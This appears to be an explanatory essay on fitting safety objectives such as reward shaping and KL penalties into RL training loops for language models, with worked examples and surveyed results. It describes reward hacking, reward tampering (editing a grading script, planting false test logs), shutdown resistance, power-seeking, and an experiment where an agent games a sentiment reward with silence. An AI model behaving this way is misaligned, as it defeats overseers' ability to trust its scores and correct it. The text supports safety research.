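# Should safety-motivated training objectives fit inside existing reinforcement learning loops?

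## What it means for a safety objective to fit an existing training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring procedure rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, first train them to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to make the models follow instructions, please human raters, solve mathematics problems and operate software. A researcher who wants these models to be safer has to decide how much of the reinforcement learning stage to keep.

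A drop-in change keeps the existing loop's sampling, scoring and updating steps and alters only a term, a setting or the data. A clean-slate objective instead replaces the loop's central goal of maximising expected reward (the model's average score).

The best short argument for drop-in changes is that developers may need safety methods soon. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out the strategy of Google DeepMind's safety researchers. They find it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI systems by 2030, and they conclude that safety work should be "anytime", meaning that a developer could put the mitigations in place quickly if the need became urgent. They therefore concentrate on methods that fit easily into current training pipelines. They grant that other approaches could offer stronger theoretical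 guarantees, but they worry that those approaches may not be ready when developers need them.

The case for starting over is that maximising reward is itself the problem, whatever the details of the loop. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an agent in control of the mechanism that computes its reward could give itself more reward than it could earn by doing its task. It would then have reason to keep running and gather resources to keep the reward coming. They cite a 2022 result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that taking control of the reward and securing it in this way is, where feasible, the optimal strategy for maximising reward. If that is right, better optimisation makes the problem worse, and a patch that doesn't change the goal won't remove the incentive.

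The two camps are partly discussing different systems. Shah and colleagues plan for systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave superintelligence to future work and rely on progress being smooth enough to test their methods along the way. Bengio and colleagues argue about the optimum, the policy that scores highest on the full training objective, and their argument gets stronger as systems get better at reaching it. One could accept both arguments and patch existing loops while working on a replacement. But this makes sense only if the patches have an effect, which depends on the details of each loop.

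### The loop, step by step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models after the text-prediction stage, describes the current training loop. The loop starts with a prompt from a dataset. The model generates a response to the prompt, or more often several, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses.

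A scorer then rates each response. It may be a reward model, a second neural network that has learned from human comparisons which responses people prefer. It may also be a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs a test suite, or another language model that acts as judge. In each case, the score is the proxy reward, the number that training optimises as a stand-in for what the designers want.

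The raw score does not go straight into the update. The algorithm first computes an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the average response to that prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models to reason, the advantage of response *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a problem and only one is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, instead takes its baseline from an additional trained network that predicts the remaining reward at each token.

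Then the algorithm updates the policy. Writing θ for the model's parameters, π for the policy, x for the prompt and y for the response, the basic step is

change in θ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x).

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes this response more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and a larger advantage of either sign produces a larger change. PPO and GRPO also clip the step to limit how much a single batch can change the policy. The loop then repeats with the new policy, often for thousands of batches.

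In the GRPO example, adding 5 to all four scores or doubling them leaves the advantages unchanged. An engineer can therefore edit the reward code to shift or rescale every score in this way and still train the same model.

### Where a change can go in

The reward is the obvious place to add a safety objective. Adding terms to the reward to guide learning, known as reward shaping, is common practice. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list work that adds terms for response length, format, style, grammar and step-by-step progress. They also warn that every added component gives the policy something new to exploit.

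A regularizer is a term that limits how far training moves the policy. The usual one is the KL penalty, which is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) of the policy from the reference policy, a frozen earlier copy of the model. PPO code usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, and GRPO code adds it to the loss, the quantity that the update step minimises. Lambert reports that many projects that train reasoning models now turn the penalty off.

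An auxiliary loss is a second quantity that the update optimises alongside the reward. The entropy bonus, for example, favours spread-out distributions over tokens, which keeps the policy from settling too early on one way of answering.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The horizon sets how many steps ahead rewards count at all. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all frameworks for training language models use γ = 1, or no discounting. If the only reward arrives at the end of a response of T tokens, discounting multiplies it by γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer shrinks to about 0.37 if the answer is 1,000 tokens long and about 0.14 if it is 2,000, so changing this one setting creates a preference for short answers.

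Finally, a researcher can change the prompts and data without changing any formulas. Expected reward is an average over situations, and the prompts determine which situations are included. Lambert cites Tülu 3, an open model whose developers ran this kind of reinforcement learning only on mathematics prompts and preserved its other abilities.

All of these count as drop-in changes. None of them tells us yet whether the change makes anything safer.

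### What safety researchers want to remove

The best documented problem is reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward to score highly through behaviour the designers did not want. Yang and colleagues describe a classic case from a boat-racing game that rewarded the agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. The problem is less obvious in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. The large model's score, called the gold reward, represented what the designers want, and the smaller models' scores served as the proxy reward. As training increased the proxy reward, the gold reward first rose and later fell.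 Training past that turning point is called overoptimization.

A second problem arises when rewards add up over many steps, because an action can then earn reward by changing what happens later. Often this is good planning. It becomes multi-step reward hacking when the earlier action sets up a later reward that the agent did not deserve. The extreme case is reward tampering, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) divides into two types. The agent may interfere with the reward function itself, as a coding agent would if it edited the script that grades its work. Or it may corrupt the information that goes into the reward function, for instance by planting a false test log.

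Maximising future reward also gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown, whatever the reward is for, because the agent collects no more reward once it is switched off. Bengio and colleagues consider self-preservation and power-seeking likely by-products of almost any goal.

The last two incentives in the loop described above matter little in the standard chat setting. As Lambert explains, an episode there consists of one prompt and one response, and the response does not determine the next prompt. The policy therefore has little future to control. The incentives begin to matter when developers train agents over long episodes with tools, files and many turns. The result Bengio and colleagues cite also applies only to the optimal policy, and only where tampering is feasible. A real training run may never get near that policy. The direct evidence of tampering in their summary is slight: one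 developer had seen one model make unsuccessful attempts.

### How much code changes, and how much the optimum changes

People who say that a safety method "fits the existing loop" may mean that it needs little new code, or that it barely changes the goal of training. These are separate claims that are easy to confuse.

Putting a minus sign in front of the reward is a one-character edit, but it turns the best policy into the worst. Direct preference optimization needs different training code because it drops the separate reward model and learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, yet Lambert describes it as a way of solving the same preference-optimization problem. It therefore doesn't meet the definition of a drop-in change, though it doesn't start from scratch either.

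When an agent is slow to find its goal, a designer can shape the reward by adding a bonus for moving in the right direction. Randløv and Alstrøm tried this in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, as Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent earned a bonus whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved farther off. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, which was a good policy under that reward.

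Which bonuses are safe from this? Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the answer. Assign to each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s', add to its reward the term

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The addition does not change which policies are optimal, whatever potential function the designer chooses.

To see why, add up the extra terms along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each in the usual way:

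[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels. All the intermediate terms cancel this way, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the episode ends in a state with potential zero, γ^T Φ(s_T) is zero. If the episode never ends, that term approaches zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. The agent's actions can't change it, so it doesn't affect which actions are best.

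In an example with three states, an agent starts in A and can only move to B. From B it can move to the goal G, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or back to A, which gives no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going straight to G has a discounted return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while moving between A and B forever has a return of 0.

Suppose the designer adds a plain bonus of 3 for every move from A to B. Finishing is now worth 3 + 9 = 12. But circling becomes optimal, because the agent collects 3 on every two-step lap, for a total of 3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8.

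Suppose instead that the designer uses potentials Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 4 and Φ(G) = 0. The step from A to B earns an extra 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6. The step back from B to A earns an extra 0.9 × 1 − 4 = −3.1, and the step from B to G earns an extra −4. Finishing is now worth 2.6 + 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 8. Each lap is worth 2.6 − 0.9 × 3.1 = −0.19, and circling forever is worth −1.

| Reward | Value of finishing | Value of circling | Optimal |
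|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 0 | Finish |
| With a plain bonus of 3 | 12 | 15.8 | Circle |
| With potential-based shaping | 8 | −1 | Finish |

In the last row, both values have dropped by exactly 1, which is Φ(A). The two additions would look similar in code, since each is a few lines in the reward function, but only one of them reverses the optimum.

With γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the term Φ(s_T) left over at the end of the episode is not discounted, so Klassen states the result with the potential of the final state set to zero. Giving final states different potentials adds an ordinary reward for ending in one state over another.

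Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward outside the potential form can change the optimal policy unless we assume more about the environment. Such a bonus may be harmless in a particular environment, but we have to check. In the three-state example, a plain bonus of 1 does no harm because finishing is then worth 10 and circling about 5.3, but circling becomes the better choice once the bonus exceeds about 2.1. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that the original converse assumed complete transition dynamics, and that Jenner and others reached a similar result in 2022 under weaker assumptions.

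Shaping that does not alter the optimum can still help the agent learn faster. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains how for algorithms that learn a table of Q-values, which are estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each state. A learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates already include the potential. Shaping therefore speeds up learning when the potential puts those initial estimates near the true values, but a bad potential slows it down.

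In GRPO, shaping doesn't even give learning a head start if the engineer adds the shaping terms into the score for the whole response. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the terms sum to minus the potential of the prompt. Every response in the group shares that prompt, so every score shifts by the same amount, and subtracting the group mean removes the shift.

Potential-based shaping can speed up training for a designer who trusts the reward, but it can't fix a flawed reward. Suppose a designer worries that an agent will gain write access to its own grading script, and gives every state with such access a potential of −5. With γ = 1, the agent loses 5 when it gains access and gets 5 back when it gives up access, or when the episode ends and the potential returns to zero. The net penalty is zero, so if tampering was optimal before, it still is.

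So the theorem's guarantee does not cover a safety term that works by changing the optimum. Like the bicycle bonus, such a term could move the optimum somewhere the designer did not intend.

### Three effects an added term can have

Asking whether the optimum changes is still too coarse, because training usually stops well short of the optimum and a changed optimum may not be a better one. We therefore need the gold-reward frontier, which is the best gold reward that training reached at each distance between the trained policy and the reference policy. Under overoptimization, this curve rises, peaks and then falls.

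An added term may change only how fast the policy learns, leaving it on the same path towards the same optimum. Potential-based shaping is the standard example, though with neural networks and limited training time, changing the speed can also change the path somewhat.

Or the term may stop training at an earlier point on the same frontier. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did this in their experiments, though they cautioned that the result could be sensitive to their training settings. The penalty formally changes the optimum because it is part of the objective, but at any given distance from the reference policy, the gold reward was no better than without it. Stopping early helps when further training would lower the gold reward, but a developer could get much the same benefit by ending the run sooner.

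The third possibility is that the term moves the frontier, so that the policy has a different gold reward at the same distance. A safety researcher should hope for this outcome, provided that the frontier moves up, which it may not. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a test of a correction for response length, with GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better as the gold measure. The correction changed the frontier but did not reduce the overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

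Distance from the reference policy allows fair comparisons only within one training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much farther from the reference policy than best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A frontier also reflects only what the gold measure scores. If that measure rates single chat responses, a method could eliminate resistance to shutdown without moving the curve. Researchers have to test directly for resistance to shutdown and for incentives to control future states.

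We judge each proposal in the following sections by which of these three effects it has, and on which of the unwanted properties. For a clean-slate objective, which no longer aims to maximize reward, we consider what the new optimum is and whether training can reach it.

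## The KL penalty in training from human feedback

The KL penalty is the best known drop-in change. A reward model's scores are most reliable on text similar to what people compared. Engineers add the penalty to keep the policy close to the reference policy, hoping that it will then produce text the reward model scores accurately.

The change to the code is small. For each response y to a prompt x, the loop computes the probability of that response under the current policy and under the frozen reference policy. The reward then becomes

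r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The engineer has to keep a second copy of the model in memory and run it on every response, but sampling, scoring and updating go on as before. Averaging over the policy's own responses gives the objective

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain class of responses with total probability p, and the new policy gives only those responses, in the same proportions. The divergence is then log(1/p). This is about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if p is one half, 6.9 if p is one in a thousand, and 13.8 if p is one in a million. Because the divergence is logarithmic, it rises slowly as those responses get rarer under the reference policy. It becomes infinite only if p is zero, a probability that language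 models hardly ever assign.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves

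J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the single best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states, the form that matters for agents.

Comparing two responses a and b removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β].

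Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the odds of a over b by an amount that is exponential in the reward difference.

Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, or splits its probability among several that tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that even a perfect reward would drive a language model to repeat its one best answer. They also list earlier experiments, from translation to code generation, in which maximising reward left models less fluent and more repetitive. With the penalty, the best policy keeps some probability on everything the reference policy might write, so the penalty removes this unwanted property of reward maximisation. It needs careful tuning to do so because, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse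 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward term still pushes the policy towards collapse and the penalty only pushes against it.

Korbak and colleagues also read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which adjusts a simpler distribution to minimize its KL divergence from the posterior. The reward is weak evidence when β is large and becomes nearly conclusive as β shrinks.

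From this they draw the strong conclusion that reinforcement learning is probably the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without a KL term produces degenerate models, yet some methods that minimise divergence from a target distribution, and don't amount to reward maximisation, do about as well as the penalised loop. They therefore attribute the success of both approaches to minimising the divergence. If they are right, a loop with a KL penalty is already not a pure reward maximiser, and the distinction between drop-in changes and clean-slate objectives is less clear than it looks.

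The Bayesian reading settles less about safety than it seems to, however, because a posterior is only as good as its likelihood. If the reward model overrates a response, the error enters the update as evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they take the reward model as given and that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They usefully distinguish between a bad target distribution, which a reward model with an exploitable error produces, and training that fails to reach its target.

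### A worked example with an exploit

Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit with probability 0.001, and the reward model scores the exploit 10 and every other response 1. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(9/β). With β = 3 the multiplier is e³, or about 20, so the odds rise from about 1 in 1,000 to about 20 in 1,000.

| β | Probability of the exploit | Average proxy reward | KL from the reference policy (nats) |
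|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.3% | 1.02 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2% | 1.18 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 89% | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| No penalty | 100% | 10 | 6.9 |

The switch is abrupt. The exploit is still rare at β = 3 but makes up half of all responses at β = 1.3. A designer who doesn't know the size of the reward error can't tell in advance which side of the switch a given β is on.

Now suppose the exploit is worthless to the designers, with a gold reward of 0, and every other response has a gold reward of 1. The average gold reward is 0.999 before training, 0.98 at the optimum for β = 3 and 0.11 at the optimum for β = 1. The penalty changes the optimum, but every optimum in the table has a lower average gold reward than the original model.

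Training is meant to make better responses more likely, so the example should also include a good answer that deserves its score of 3. At β = 1, training multiplies the good answer's odds relative to an ordinary response by 7.4 and the exploit's by about 8,100. Raising β to 9 cuts the exploit's factor to 2.7, but it also cuts the good answer's to 1.25. The penalty depends only on how probable a response was under the reference policy, not on whether it deserves its high score, so a coefficient large enough to suppress the exploit also suppresses the improvement.

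A real run may stop far short of this optimum, because the loop can only reinforce an exploit that appears among the sampled responses. An exploit with a probability of 0.001 per response would appear about 100 times in a run of 100,000 responses, even if the policy never changed. An exploit with a probability of one in a billion would most likely never appear.

### Gold reward in experiments

Gao and colleagues studied empirically how real reward models err, and most later work copies their experiment. Their gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling.

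Simple curves fitted the results. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling the gold reward followed

R = d (a − b d),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d (a − b log d).

The constant a describes the early gains and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With PPO, a stayed nearly constant and b shrank as the proxy grew, so the peak came later and higher. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so the bigger policy didn't overoptimize sooner.

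These formulas summarize data and don't follow from a theory, but one of them successfully predicted new results. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it held up to n = 60,000. They attribute most of the eventual decline to the proxy failing on text unlike its training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, because that was true for the range of lengths in its training data.

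None of these PPO runs used a KL penalty. The finding that the penalty acts like early stopping comes from a separate comparison, which varied the penalty coefficient for a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL distance, a penalised run had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalised one, but no higher gold reward.

The formula for the optimum explains the gain in proxy reward. No policy at the same distance from the reference policy, or closer, has a higher expected proxy reward than π*. A penalised run should therefore gain more proxy reward per nat of KL divergence, but the formula doesn't guarantee more gold reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a limit on distance, which shrinks the region training searches but leaves training maximising the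 same faulty proxy inside it.

This one comparison supports only tentative conclusions. Gao and colleagues mostly used PPO's default settings, and they suspected the result was sensitive to them. PPO's limit on each update also partly restrained even their unpenalised runs, and they could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so they advised caution in extrapolating the curves to systems that could.

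Later work has reproduced the rise and fall of the gold reward with openly available models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found it under standard PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, flipped a quarter of the labels to make the set-up more realistic, since human raters often disagree. With a single reward model, they needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and this significantly reduced the policy's final gold reward. When they combined several reward models into a cautious score, a coefficient of 0.01, one-twentieth as large, was enough.

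*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a sweep over KL coefficients in which the gold reward rose consistently only near the reference policy. The paper explains that the region where a reward model is accurate has an irregular shape. A limit on distance from the reference policy that is tight enough to exclude every region where the reward model is inaccurate also excludes good responses farther out.

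If the penalty works like early stopping, a well-timed stop should do at least as well. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a run of the open model Llama2-7B that stopped when a reward-hacking detector signaled did better, as judged by GPT-4, than a run with the ordinary reward model and a KL penalty.

Other recent results favour the penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared it with an objective that rewards varied outputs but has no reference policy. Training under that objective was fragile. One mid-sized model overoptimized severely at KL distances where a smaller and a larger model did not immediately collapse. Well-tuned training with the KL penalty remained stable and close to the reference policy.

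*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes closest to a reversal. It compared several regularizers on small Qwen 2.5 models, tuning the strength of each. Unregularized training mostly brought only a modest improvement over the initial policy. The KL penalty did reasonably well, though gradient regularization usually beat it. Because the evaluation used early stopping, the penalty apparently had some benefit that early stopping did not provide. But a win rate at each method's best setting doesn't show the gold reward at equal distances from the initial policy. The penalty may have raised the frontier, or it may have made training steadier and so helped the policy get further along the old one.

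The newest scaling study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its law relates performance to the KL budget and the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and fits the results with an R² between 97% and 99%. The study optimised by best-of-n sampling and by directly tilting the policy towards reward, so it leaves open whether a KL penalty improves a PPO run.

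The finding that the penalty acts like early stopping is plausible but not firmly established. Most of the evidence fits it, and the exceptions concern training stability more than the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Even if the penalty does no harm beyond slowing the policy's movement, developers who want the policy to move far from its starting point have reason to drop it. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models, omits it for that reason.

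### When extreme reward errors are common

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that, for some kinds of reward error, a small KL divergence does not guarantee that a policy is safe. The experiments above suggested that it would, because problems appeared as the divergence grew. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

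The proxy reward can be modeled as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The key property of X is how quickly very large errors become rare under the reference policy. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, and light-tailed if it shrinks at least as fast as some decaying exponential.

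In one heavy-tailed case, an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. A new policy can match the reference policy except that it produces errors above t with probability 10/t. If t is 1,000, the new policy produces such errors in 1% of its responses. Each adds at least 1,000 points to the proxy reward, so the average rises by more than 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats. If t is 1,000,000, such an error occurs once in 100,000 responses. The average gain is still more than 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. Replacing 10 with a larger number can make the gain arbitrarily large, and a large enough t still makes the divergence arbitrarily small.

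The same construction fails for a light tail. If an error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the construction requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold. The reward per response grows with t, but the response becomes rarer so fast that the divergence doesn't fall.

If V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference policy has almost the same average V. So the proxy reward can be enormous while the true value barely changes from its level before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for π* also fails when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, because the normalising constant Z is infinite for every positive β. The penalised objective then has no maximum.

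They also proved a result for the opposite case, in which the error and the true value are both light-tailed. If the two are independent and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty increases the true value at the optimum without bound, so there is no overoptimization to prevent.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B. They used the models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The Pythia scores on random text and the Starling scores on Llama's responses looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. The Starling scores on random text were ambiguous. The best sequence from the search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence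 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests measure the tail of the whole reward, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of its error, and no search can cover every possible sequence.

However, light tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and true value are not independent. If the largest errors fall on mediocre responses, selecting for a high proxy reward selects mediocre responses even when the tails are light. The penalty can therefore fail because of either heavy tails or dependent errors, and the experiments so far point to dependent errors.

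The theorem also doesn't imply that training will end in catastrophe, because the catastrophic policies are only one of many families that score highly. Kwa and colleagues expect that in an ordinary penalised run, the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, and the true value may then grow too. They worry more about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy in such a run can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

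There is also disagreement about whether anyone would notice. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the same result, warned that such a policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time, so a sample of its outputs might reveal nothing. A commenter replied that training has to sample the extreme rewards to learn from them, and that they would appear as outliers in the logs. The author agreed and changed "impossible" to "difficult". The commenter seems right about current training loops, as long as someone checks the logs.

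A bounded reward, such as a grader's score of 0 or 1, rules out the catastrophic case because it can't have a heavy tail. It can still be exploited, as the worked example shows with scores no higher than 10. Bounding also has a drawback where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose designer clips its profits and losses, so that its reward no longer reflects the full size of the largest ones.

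Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, confirmed the theoretical weakness and tested it in training. In some experiments they made the rewards heavy-tailed, and in others they attacked the reward through particular tokens. In both, a penalty based on Rényi divergence kept proxy and gold reward in better agreement. Rényi divergence is a relative of KL that gives more weight to rare, greatly amplified outputs. The experiments show what happens if the tails are heavy, but not how often developers will meet such tails in practice.

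### When the reference policy is an imitation

The penalty also depends on the reference policy, which Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* is less trustworthy than it looks. A language model is first trained to predict human text. Designers may trust the people who wrote that text not to do certain things, but the penalty keeps the policy close to the predictor rather than to those people.

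A policy can stay close in KL divergence to a model that predicts a trusted person well, and still diverge greatly from that person. Suppose the person never performs some act, and a model trained on their behaviour gives the act a probability of 1% but otherwise matches the person. The model is an excellent predictor, since the person's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly incurs no KL penalty, but it performs the act 1% of the time, and its divergence from the person is infinite.

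Reinforcement learning can make this much worse by finding behaviour that the predictor hasn't ruled out. Cohen and colleagues prove the point for an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have generated the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that predicts the person well can be modified to search for the actions that bring the most reward once some event E has happened. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can separate them. If the change adds Δ bits to the program, the predictor must give the modified version at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

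A policy that waits for E and then follows the instruction therefore diverges from the predictor by at most about Δ bits in total, however long it goes on maximising reward afterwards. Δ can be small, because "add up the rewards" is a short program and simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. More training data helps only by leaving fewer such events, which it does extraordinarily slowly. In the setting that worries Cohen and colleagues, nearly maximal reward requires taking control of the reward mechanism, and a KL limit would have to be quite tight to prevent it.

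No real language model is such a predictor, so they looked for a milder version of the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. One copy of Mixtral played a student, and a trained agent played the teacher. The agent was rewarded for the positive sentiment of each student reply, and Mixtral also served as the reference policy. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They therefore built the agent so that its KL divergence from the reference policy could not exceed a set limit, either 10 or 20 nats, over a 256-token episode.

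The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and a silent exchange fits many replies into one episode. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used most of the budget in the first few turns to establish the silence, and continuing it used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's transcripts to those of the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time, and to those of the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

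A limit of 10 nats allows the agent to adopt any behaviour that the reference policy shows in at least one episode out of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates. Longer episodes didn't weaken the effect, because more of the episode came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to watch the total divergence over an episode, since a low average per token can hide a complete change of behaviour.

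The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can push an imitative model into a simple pattern that people would hardly ever follow, while incurring only a small KL penalty. As the authors acknowledge, it doesn't show that reward-maximising strategies in general are simple enough for this to work. It covers one task, with a crude reward and three or four runs per setting, and the behaviour it produced, silence towards a student, is very different from seizing control of a reward mechanism.

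Cohen and colleagues also don't want to abandon KL divergence. They show that a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any event, would be worse. Under that limit, only the reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. A limit on KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference policy stays impossible.

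Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy to a pessimistic imitator, which would consider all the plausible models of the trusted person and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is among them, staying close to the imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the person. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the agent stops and asks for help. The training loop could keep its KL term and use the imitator as the reference, but it would also have to handle these requests. However, Cohen and colleagues know of no tractable way to build the imitator, and they hesitate to recommend a small ensemble as a substitute where a mistake could be catastrophic.

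## Regularizers meant to improve on the KL penalty, and how to test them

The KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, whether or not the reward model is accurate on the outputs the policy is moving toward. Researchers have tried to replace it with more selective regularizers, and usually report a higher gold reward than with a KL penalty or no regularizer. But a regularizer that only slowed training could produce the same result.

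### How to tell a changed optimum from a delay

Suppose the gold reward follows the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the reward peaks at 3.09 when d is about 10. Suppose also that d increases by one every 100 steps in an unregularized run, and that a regularizer halves that rate and has no other effect.

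| Training steps | Gold reward without the regularizer | Gold reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 2.59 |
| 2,000 | 2.03 | 3.09 |
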